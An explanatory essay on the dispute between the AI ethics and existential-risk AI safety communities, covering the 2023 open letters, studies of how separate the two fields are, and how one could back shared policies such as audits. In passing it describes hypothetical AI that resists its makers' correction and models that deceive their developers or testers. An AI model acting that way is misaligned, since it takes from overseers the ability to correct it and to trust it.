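# How AI safety advocates seek support from the AI ethics community without changing its priorities

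## Who are the two communities, and why did they fall out?

Two groups of researchers and advocates work to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about which dangers matter most. The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use: discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and unaccountable corporate power. The existential-risk community, which usually calls itself the AI safety community, works mainly on the chance that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. Both want governments to regulate AI companies, so some existential-risk advocates have asked the AI ethics community to act with them on particular policies while each side keeps its own priorities. The background to these requests is a public quarrel in the spring of 2023, when prominent AI ethics researchers accused the existential-risk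 community of drawing attention away from people whom AI was already hurting.

### What each community works on

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström says AI ethics deals with subjects such as biased systems and their effect on social justice, misinformation spread through deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy, and AI's energy use. The field grew out of research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). Many of its researchers meet at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), whose members study problems such as faulty algorithms that deny patients life-saving care. Others work at independent institutes such as Data & Society, a nonprofit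 that does empirical research on the social implications of AI and automation, as its director told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023).

A typical question from the AI ethics community is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", the subtitle of a 2021 paper better known as "Stochastic Parrots". The nickname compares a language model, which produces text by predicting likely words, to a bird that repeats speech without understanding it. The emphasis is on the people who build such systems and the people harmed by them.

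The title of Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", is a typical question from the existential-risk side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning in steps. Nobody knows how to specify in full what people want from a machine, so a system may end up pursuing something slightly different. Whatever it pursues, it will get further if it stays switched on, keeps its goal intact and gathers resources. If it can also improve its own abilities, and each improvement makes the next one easier, it may quickly surpass human intelligence. Once its makers notice the fault and try to correct it, the system will have a reason to resist and perhaps the means to succeed. The community also worries about people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

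Bristow and colleagues trace these concerns to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on its intended course. The community's present members, though, come largely from a network of people whose main motive is to prevent human extinction. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to its offshoot longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the lives of future generations. The community's most important organisations for the events of 2023 are the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

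Very rich donors have backed the existential-risk side. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. AI ethics researchers are paid by universities, nonprofits and sometimes the industry they criticise. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", oversaw ethical AI research at Google and later became chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Which side has more money is a source of tension. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers see the other community as better organised and better at placing sympathetic people in influential posts, but that some in the existential-risk community dispute that there is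 any imbalance of resources.

### The quarrel of 2023

The dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and released on 28 March. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The institute now lists 31,810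 signatures.

The letter's drafters cited "Stochastic Parrots" in their first footnote, alongside Carlsmith's report, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not want their work used that way and replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed the good parts. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do and shifts responsibility from the companies that build it to the machine. They also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to a technological future that somebody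 else has already chosen.

Their central complaint concerned omission. The letter, they wrote, dealt with none of the ongoing harms, and they named three:

- the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, for the profit of a few companies
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information
- the concentration of power in few hands, which worsens inequality

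The charge that the letter addressed "none" of these harms is overstated, because the institute had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and had called for watermarks, which bear directly on synthetic media. The charge is correct about exploited workers and taken data, which the letter doesn't mention. The four instead wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people whom AI systems affect most, such as migrants at digitally policed borders, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken.

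Mitchell also told Reuters that nobody could say what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She added that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered critics on the day of the reply. It offered total training computation as a rough measure of a system's power. It listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and the concentration of economic power as harms that "merit work to solve", pointed to the institute's support for the EU's AI Act, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges". On hype, it conceded that the institute might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive. These answers were reasonable, but they came only after the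 criticism, in a document that far fewer people were likely to read than the letter.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It doesn't call for any particular law or policy. The centre wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears and see how many others shared them. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed when it appeared on 30 May, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

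Those three signatures fed the suspicion that companies were advertising the power of their own products, and the Los Angeles Times raised the possibility of a marketing ploy in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Bender objected on Twitter the same day, writing that people should worry about the real harms that corporations do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quoted her, and its columnist also complained that the signatories had passed over slower damage to society. The Center for AI Safety had tried to head off this criticism. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff called it "crucial" to address harms that people already felt, but the sentence that people signed did not mention those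 harms.

In June, the AI ethics community published its own statement at FAccT, its annual conference, in Chicago. The first 150 or so signatories included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both advised the White House on AI policy, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. The signatories wrote that their research had long anticipated the harms now in the news. They urged policymakers to use existing tools for designing, auditing or resisting AI systems, and did not mention extinction.

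### The distraction claim

All these objections share the distraction claim, which is that talk of extinction diverts something scarce from present harms. The claim has three versions, which differ in what critics think is diverted.

- Attention: journalists, readers and researchers have limited time for AI, and they give to extinction some of the time that they would otherwise have given to present harms.
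- Money: donors, grant-makers and young researchers put funds and working years into preventing extinction that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.
- Political will: legislators and regulators spend their effort on rules for future systems, while the systems that companies sell now escape regulation.

Each version compares the world with one in which people talked less about extinction. More newspaper stories about extinction would therefore not confirm the attention version, because the newspaper may also be running more stories about discrimination. One of the three versions can also be true while another is false. If a parliament held hearings on runaway AI and then passed a law on deepfakes, critics would be right about attention but wrong about political will.

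Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, restated the claim as a formal argument. Their first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, it helps technology executives dominate policy debates while pressing for self-regulation, it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write bills about future systems. Their second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from harms that AI does today. This version covers attention and political will well but money less well, because "investment" in the first premise means capital flowing into AI companies, whereas AI ethics researchers also complain about grants and recruits going to the rival field.

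Some critics also accuse companies or their allies of raising the alarm about extinction *in order to* distract. The distraction claim could be true without this intent, since sincere people can crowd out a cause by accident. A deliberate attempt to distract could also fail.

Häggström attributes the conflict mainly to this kind of competition, real or perceived, for attention and resources. At first glance, he finds it odd that two fields that both want AI to benefit society should be hostile at all. He models the competition with two neighbouring fields, A and B, inside a larger field C. If C has a fixed pool of attention, whatever A gains B loses. But interest in A may also draw people to C as a whole, which could leave B with more attention than before. He argues that only evidence can settle which of these happens.

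Häggström found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of taking attention away from it. The existential-risk researchers he talks to almost never complain about the work AI ethicists do, only about being told to stop their own. Häggström says openly that his sympathies lie with AI safety, and his observation rests on his own reading and conversations. It is also weak evidence about who is at fault, since a group that already gets the headlines has little reason to complain of being crowded out. He acknowledges this by asking whether the crowding-out is real before he assigns blame.

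The two communities have also shown contempt for each other. Bristow and colleagues report that some existential-risk advocates dismissed AI ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

Häggström's other point is that the claim's moral force depends on whether existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, has called that risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, almost any attention it gets is wasted, but if the danger is real, some diversion might be justified. People could therefore agree on every figure about newspaper coverage and grants and still disagree about whether a diversion matters.

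### Where the picture of two camps fails

Bristow and colleagues argue that much of the usual description of the two camps is caricature. In the stereotype, AI ethics researchers blame society, scoff at the hype and care about bias, while existential-risk researchers see a technical puzzle, believe the hype and care about extinction. Some differences are real, though, and arguably the deepest is over how likely AI is to escape human control. The camps also differ in their values. Existential-risk researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics researchers lean towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

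They object that these differences do not divide people into two groups. Specialists also disagree about whether intelligence can be measured, whether AI companies hold an undemocratic amount of power, whether it is dangerous to publish a model's inner workings for anyone to use, and how much influence anyone has over the direction of technology. A person's answer to one of these questions only weakly predicts their answers to the others. Both the political left and the right include people who take runaway AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

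Plenty of people fit neither stereotype. The economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree with both communities because they fear that excessive caution will slow down a beneficial technology. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "d/acc", a programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Others belong to both communities. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) brought a concern about AI that acts with growing independence to FAccT, the AI ethics community's own conference. Two months later, one of them, Alan Chan, wrote an essay for *Time* with Jan Brauner, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), in which they argued that the danger of catastrophe was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for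 responsible AI, signed the extinction statement.

Such cases show that the categories overlap, but not by how much. Bristow and colleagues worked largely from press articles, blogs and social media posts, and withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so their paper is a better guide to the range of opinion than to how many people hold each view. The caricature still has force even though it is inaccurate. Bristow and colleagues worry that people who hear often enough that they belong to a camp will begin to behave as though they did.

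### Why "safety" and "ethics" are disputed words

The two communities' dispute is partly about their names. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for preventing extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it causes police to wrongly arrest. Using "ethics" for only one of the fields is also misleading, because effective altruism and longtermism are themselves positions in moral philosophy, and whether to protect people who do not yet exist is as much an ethical question as whether a hiring system is fair. The label also reduces a broad discipline to a checklist of software faults.

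The usual substitutes are no better. "Near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, and it is inaccurate, because discrimination will not end soon. "Long-term" flatters those who use it, and Häggström wants to drop it because many experts by 2024 expected the decisive advances within the decade. "Alignment", the technical word for making an AI system do what people want, can become a euphemism when someone has lost a job or a loan because of the supposed misalignment. The existential-risk community uses "existential" for threats to the survival of the species, while many in AI ethics use it for threats to the survival of particular people or communities.

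In June 2023, the FAccT signatories also used the contested language of safety, telling policymakers that the tools "to help build a safer technological future" were already available.

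## How separate are the two communities in practice?

Open letters and Twitter posts show how prominent people in the two communities spoke about each other in 2023, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of researchers who stayed out of the dispute. Two studies used the academic literature to examine this larger group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) examines who writes papers with whom, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how researchers in each field write about the other. Both studies found a wide separation, though their headline figures exaggerate it. Both also use "AI safety" to cover much more than the work of the existential-risk community.

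### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller released their study in December 2025 and published it the following July through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two fields together. They searched about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for keywords taken from surveys of each field. The safety list included "loss of control", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", and the ethics list included "algorithmic bias", "worker surveillance" and "copyright".

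The keyword search included too many papers. In a test on 225 papers of known type, it found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. So Roytburg and Miller used a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each of the 11,831 papers left after the search as mainly about safety, ethics or neither. This step reduced the set to 6,442 papers.

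Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by luck, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But 111 out of 120 is 92.5%, so the reported figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, and the true kappa would be somewhat lower.

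Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to form links with others like themselves. Here it means the share of all links that join two members of the same field. The baseline for comparison is the homophily that random links would produce, which is 50% for two fields of equal size and 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) if one field has 70% of the members.

Roytburg and Miller built two networks. The author network links people who have written a paper together, and its homophily is 83.1%. The paper network links papers that share an author, and its homophily is 71.2%. Their headline claim, that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field, comes from the author network.

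Part of the 83.1% results from the method. Authors get their labels from the papers they write, and the same papers create the links between them. When five people write an ethics paper together, they gain ten links to one another, and the paper also makes all five more likely to be labelled as ethics authors. The paper network largely avoids this problem because it links separate papers by the same person. Almost 29% of its links join a safety paper to an ethics paper.

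The study's table of authors weakens the headline further, because 51% of authors with two or more papers are "mixed", meaning that they have published in both fields. A measure with only two labels must either assign each of them to one field, for instance the one where they have more papers, or leave out their links. If a researcher with three safety papers and one ethics paper counts as a safety researcher, her links to other safety researchers become evidence of separation, even though she works in both fields. The 83.1% is a share of links between people, so it does not mean that 83% of researchers keep to their own field.

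The 51% figure has its own weakness, since a person can count as "mixed" without working on both sides of any real dispute. Someone who writes one paper on explaining a model's outputs and another on transparency for its users may be counted in both categories, even though the work is much the same.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% for 88.1%. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the table ranks authors. Removing the best-connected authors raised homophily in the author network to 90.7%. Removing the best-connected papers instead raised homophily among safety papers by 15% but slightly lowered it among ethics papers. Much of the safety field's contact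 with ethics therefore seems to come through a small number of papers.

Other figures in the same table make this dependence on a few authors look less unusual. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1% of authors still accounted for 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% for 86.4%. They present the fall of the top 1%'s share to zero after 100 removals as a sign of fragility, but the same thing happened in the shuffled network. Scientific collaboration in general depends on a few prolific people, and the divide between safety and ethics adds only a few percentage points to the top authors' share.

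Safety and ethics researchers are also farther apart in the co-authorship network than expected by chance. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked through co-authors, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. But the share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, so some of the distance arises because ethics researchers have few co-authorship links to anyone.

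### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Two researchers can work apart and still read or argue with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of engagement between the fields.

Radical confrontation is an active attempt to discredit the other field. It can do some good, because a sharp critic may expose assumptions that a field has stopped noticing, or show whose evidence counts and whose research gets funded. It does harm when people attribute bad motives to opponents or dismiss their work as trivial. Newcomers then encounter animosity before they hear any arguments, and mixed or uncertain positions get less attention.

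Researchers who disengage refuse to discuss the dispute, often in the name of neutrality. They may say that everyone should focus on the technical work, or treat the dispute as a clash of personalities. This avoids conflict for a while, but it also leaves caricatures uncorrected, such as the belief that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist or that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms.

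In compartmentalised coexistence, the two fields share conferences and committees but don't engage with each other's ideas. One works on fairness and the other on alignment, and nobody asks how the work fits together. Both fields gain visibility and can maintain a coalition, but problems that belong to both may go unstudied, and each field may reinvent what the other already knows. Coexistence also makes it easy for a group to co-opt another's concerns, invoking them as cover without changing its own aims or methods.

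Critical bridging combines open disagreement with joint work. It might involve holding a structured debate, defining a problem that involves both kinds of harm, or designing an evaluation together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this mode because it deals with the friction directly without requiring anyone to give up a real disagreement. They concede that it isn't always possible, and that confrontation would be more useful in some settings, where bridging might dilute regulation.

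In the latest revision of their paper, they applied the scheme to 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the fields. The ethics half is everything published since 2018 at FAccT and at AIES, another conference on AI and ethics. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so the safety half combines an earlier collection of safety papers with work from individual researchers and 35 laboratories and institutes, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

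GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper's authors deal with the other field's positions, and integration is how far they bring the concerns of both fields into one framework. Papers that score high on both count as critical bridging, and papers that score low on both count as disengaged. High engagement with low integration counts as radical confrontation, and the reverse counts as coexistence.

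Of the 3,536 papers with full text, 95.4% were disengaged. The other 163 divided as follows:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |

Ethics researchers were thus more than four times as likely as safety researchers to confront the other field. The contrast is similar among papers that mention the other field, where 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers were confrontational. This fits Häggström's impression that most demands for the other side to step back come from AI ethics. Still, this amounts to only 26 confrontational papers in about eight years.

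Even the figure of 32 may overstate the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define radical confrontation as an effort to discredit, but their scales also include careful critics who engage closely with the other field and reject its framework. One of their examples is a paper whose authors argue that fears of losing control of AI depend on the assumption that AI systems work better than they often do, which is an ordinary scholarly objection.

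The measure fits the definition less well for disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal, but a low score on two scales cannot show that anyone refused. They instructed the model to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field *as a field*, even if it uses that field's methods. Someone who measures the errors of a facial recognition system and never mentions extinction counts as disengaged, although she may have had no reason to mention it. The two fields also don't ignore each other completely, since 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mention the other field, usually in passing.

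The scoring is shaky. To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored the 172 papers it had first put in one of the three rarer modes and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model, by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. They call this an independent human check, but the higher figures are not independent because they had read the model's reasons before settling on their final scores.

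Even if the model had wrongly marked 3% of the disengaged papers as disengaged, the main result would hold, because more than 92% of all papers would still be disengaged. However, about 100 more papers would belong in the rarer modes, which would greatly change the comparison between those modes.

### What counts as "safety" in these studies

Existential-risk advocates should be careful about assuming that the safety papers in either dataset reflect their concerns. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Data & Society's Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, many of which Roytburg and Miller had also covered. The two classifications agreed closely on ethics, but Silva's safety category was narrower because Roytburg and Miller had included general research on robustness and explanation. Even so, only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about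 controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find faults, or training them to behave.

The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted by risk are similar. They applied the label "suboptimal modeling choices" 282 times and "agent shutdown resistance" 34 times. Much of what these studies count as AI safety is technical work by people who may have no strong views on extinction. Neither study includes blog posts, where a good deal of the writing about extinction appears.

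Both studies also assume the two-camp division that Bristow and colleagues reject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they adopted it for convenience. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, although they consider it a natural candidate for bridging the two camps.

Silva's figures show that the separation is lopsided, which a single homophily score cannot show. Almost two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at the mainstream machine-learning and language-technology conferences, where safety researchers also publish, but only 63 safety papers, or 3%, appeared at the three ethics conferences. Eleven percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

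Silva and Oduro conclude from this that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people. Some of the gap follows from their definitions, since they count most research on social bias as ethics. They anticipated this objection and recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three had abstracts that described the racial harm in safety terms. They read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a discussion of race later in a paper, but an abstract is a fair guide to what its authors want readers to notice.

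### Problems that both fields work on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose to connect the research problems of AI safety and AI ethics. They leave reconciling the communities and their worldviews to others, because that would need sociological and anthropological research. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including uninterpretable models, unreliable benchmarks, opaque training data, malicious use and weak governance.

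The two fields often work on the same problems with different aims. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable for harm, while safety researchers ask how to keep a system reliable throughout its life. On interpretability, ethics researchers want explanations that people can use when a machine makes a decision about them, while safety researchers want to inspect a model's inner workings.

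Papers that engage directly with the other field tend to be about whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the bridging papers and 31% of the confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Researchers who bridge the fields might use a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to ask whose preferences should count. Confrontational researchers may deny that contested values can be combined into a single target. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

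Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used another language model to find themes in the 163 papers, without checking its coding against a human's. They suggest five subjects for joint work:

- What safety tests can establish. Researchers in both fields doubt that benchmarks measure what developers claim.
- How one safeguard can undermine another. Filters for toxic language, for example, can make a model more biased against marginalised groups.
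- Who should control open models, which anyone can download. Safety researchers worry about misuse, and ethics researchers about cost and corporate power.
- What happens when many AI systems interact, which only six of the papers covered.
- How to bring public oversight into the race between AI developers.

The conflict between safeguards is perhaps the most promising of these, because a safety measure is already causing harm. Silva lists several studies in which toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors or alignment training harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these studies were presented as ethics research.

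Public oversight looks promising for another reason. It was discussed in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields, one of the 21 ethics papers that bridged them, and seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that safety advocates who want independent audits may find allies among their critics.

One pattern supports the worry about co-optation. Papers in the three rarer modes mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42–50% against 35%), but a smaller share discussed ways to reduce it (18–25% against 30%). These differences are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they justify only further study.

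### What the silence means for strategy

In these papers, the two communities mostly ignore each other rather than attack each other. An existential-risk advocate who approaches a randomly chosen ethics researcher will probably meet someone who has published nothing about the dispute. That researcher may never have heard the case for working together, and an advocate who begins by answering the attacks of 2023 may be bringing up a quarrel the researcher had no part in. But silence does not imply sympathy. Some researchers ignore talk of extinction because they think it deserves no reply, and we cannot distinguish them from those who have never given it much thought by counting papers.

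The silence may also be limited to academic papers, where reviewers discourage insults and authors must stick to a topic. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places the debate on Twitter/X, at conferences, in preprints, in public bets between opposing researchers and in the media. Neither bibliometric study measures social media, campaigns or forums such as LessWrong, where much of the existential-risk community writes. A few people with large followings could make relations between the communities hostile without adding to the 32 papers.

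Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Seventy-seven of those surveyed identified with more than one research area, but the options were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research, which do not correspond closely to safety and ethics. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the others. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through IASEAI's conference, so they probably reached people who were unusually willing to mix. Even there, one interviewee thought the opportunities for bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

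A request for joint action that lets each side keep its own priorities falls between coexistence and critical bridging. Like coexistence, it carries a risk of co-optation. It comes closer to bridging if the advocates openly admit the disagreement and let the other side help design the joint work. Neither study shows how often such requests succeed, because co-authorship networks do not record shared campaigns, jointly signed letters or support for the same law.

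## How can one community support the other without changing its priorities?

An existential-risk advocate can ask an AI ethics researcher to support a law without asking her to worry about extinction. Suppose he wants independent auditors to inspect AI models before companies sell them. He hopes the auditors will catch a model that deceives its developers, and she hopes they will catch one that turns down loan applicants because of their race. If one law would let auditors look for both faults, they can campaign for it together and then return to their own work.

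The AI safety advocate first looks for a measure that both communities favour for different reasons, such as audits of AI systems. He then asks his partner in AI ethics to support it for her own reasons, by explaining how audits would expose discrimination. He doesn't try to change which problems she considers most important, even once the campaign is under way, and he doesn't present her signature as evidence that she fears human extinction.

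Policies and priorities are easy to confuse. An AI ethics researcher who has never thought about audits may come to support them after reading a draft law. The strategy allows this change of mind about a policy. Her priorities would shift if she began to rank extinction above discrimination, which the strategy neither requires nor aims for. The safety advocate keeps his own ranking too, and he should say what it is if she asks.

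### How the strategy differs from persuasion

Sociologists who study protest movements use the word "frame" for the way people understand a problem: what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do about it. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, studied how a movement brings its frame into line with the interests, values and beliefs of possible supporters. Sociologists distinguish four such processes, and each has an equivalent in AI campaigning:

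- Frame bridging: a movement links up with people who already hold compatible views on an issue but have no tie to the movement. An advocate of audits contacts a civil-rights group that already wants them.
- Frame amplification: a movement clarifies or strengthens a value that its audience already holds. The advocate stresses that companies should answer for what they sell.
- Frame extension: a movement widens its stated aims to take in concerns that matter to possible allies. An organisation founded to prevent extinction adds discrimination to its mission statement.
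- Frame transformation: a movement persuades people to replace their understanding of a problem with a new one. The advocate convinces an ethics researcher that biased lending is a minor symptom of humanity's failure to control its machines.

The strategy relies on frame bridging, with some amplification, and does not use transformation. (A bridging message, meaning any appeal from one community to the other, could use all four types of frame alignment.) Activists in West Germany used frame bridging when they campaigned against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the late 1980s, linking their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. But frame bridging works only where the two sides' views are already compatible. The two AI communities may have compatible views about audits but incompatible ones about whether AI will soon surpass human intelligence,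 so advocates have to look for partners one issue at a time.

Frame extension is a harder case, since the movement changes its own stated aims and leaves its partner's alone. Members often quarrel over ideological purity, efficiency and turf as a result. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, ordinary members extended the frame in ways their leaders disliked, which made the movement less stable. An existential-risk organisation that adds discrimination to its mission can expect its donors to ask why. It can also expect AI ethics researchers to check whether its budget and staff have changed along with the mission statement, since the extension is co-optation if they haven't.

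### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

The best-developed case for the strategy draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that AI policy researchers use such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the two sides share a practical problem that needs urgent attention. A disagreement counts as intractable if nobody will settle it soon or the people involved lack the time to argue it through, even if somebody will settle it one day. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

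Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the two communities could agree:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate against AI-made disinformation
- limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people see and value

People can support the same rules on transparency and privacy for very different reasons. One supporter might want to restrain companies that profit from watching their users. Another might fear "value lock-in", in which one generation acquires the means to impose its values on all later ones.

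Much of Stix and Maas's argument depends on the claim that a united community has more influence than a divided one. If the two groups quarrel in public, policymakers may come to see both as interest groups rather than experts, and a coalition with worse aims may get its own view of AI into law first. They support the claim with three historical cases. In nanotechnology, a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. Biologists, by contrast, agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and a group of natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

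These cases are a weak argument for an alliance between AI ethics and AI safety. The biologists at Asilomar were setting standards for their own field, and the arms-control scientists were spreading a theory of nuclear deterrence they shared. Neither group had to work with people who considered its main concern a distraction. Three hand-picked cases also can't show how often a public quarrel damages policy. Stix and Maas claim only that division "may have contributed" to the trouble in nanotechnology.

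An agreement between the two communities may break down easily, because allies who have never discussed their reasons don't know where their agreement ends. Suppose both communities get an audit law passed, and a new model then passes every test for discrimination but deceives its testers. Safety advocates may demand that the company withdraw the model, while the ethics community may see no reason to help.

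Two groups can also agree too early. If they hurry to support policy X, they might miss a policy Y that both would have preferred if they had kept talking. Or they may agree only on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, since the groups stop debating their differences and still get no policy. They recommend tying every agreement to a specific action, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

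Their first policy area shows why this advice matters. Most researchers in both fields could probably agree that people should think about misuse before they publish, but many would disagree about whether a company should be allowed to release a powerful model for anyone to download.

Stix and Maas also acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the underlying debate is stuck, which some people deny. A researcher who thinks the argument for extinction risk is bad may prefer to refute it.

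### Earlier attempts to reconcile near-term and long-term concerns

Before 2023, people who proposed a truce usually described the division as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called this division a mistake and gave each side a reason to take the other's work seriously. People who worry about the distant future should care about current policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could affect long-term outcomes. People who work on immediate problems could benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

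Both reasons appeal to aims the listener already has, as the strategy requires. But the second is less attractive, because Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh are offering AI ethics researchers the existential-risk community's forecasts, which many of those researchers reject as speculation.

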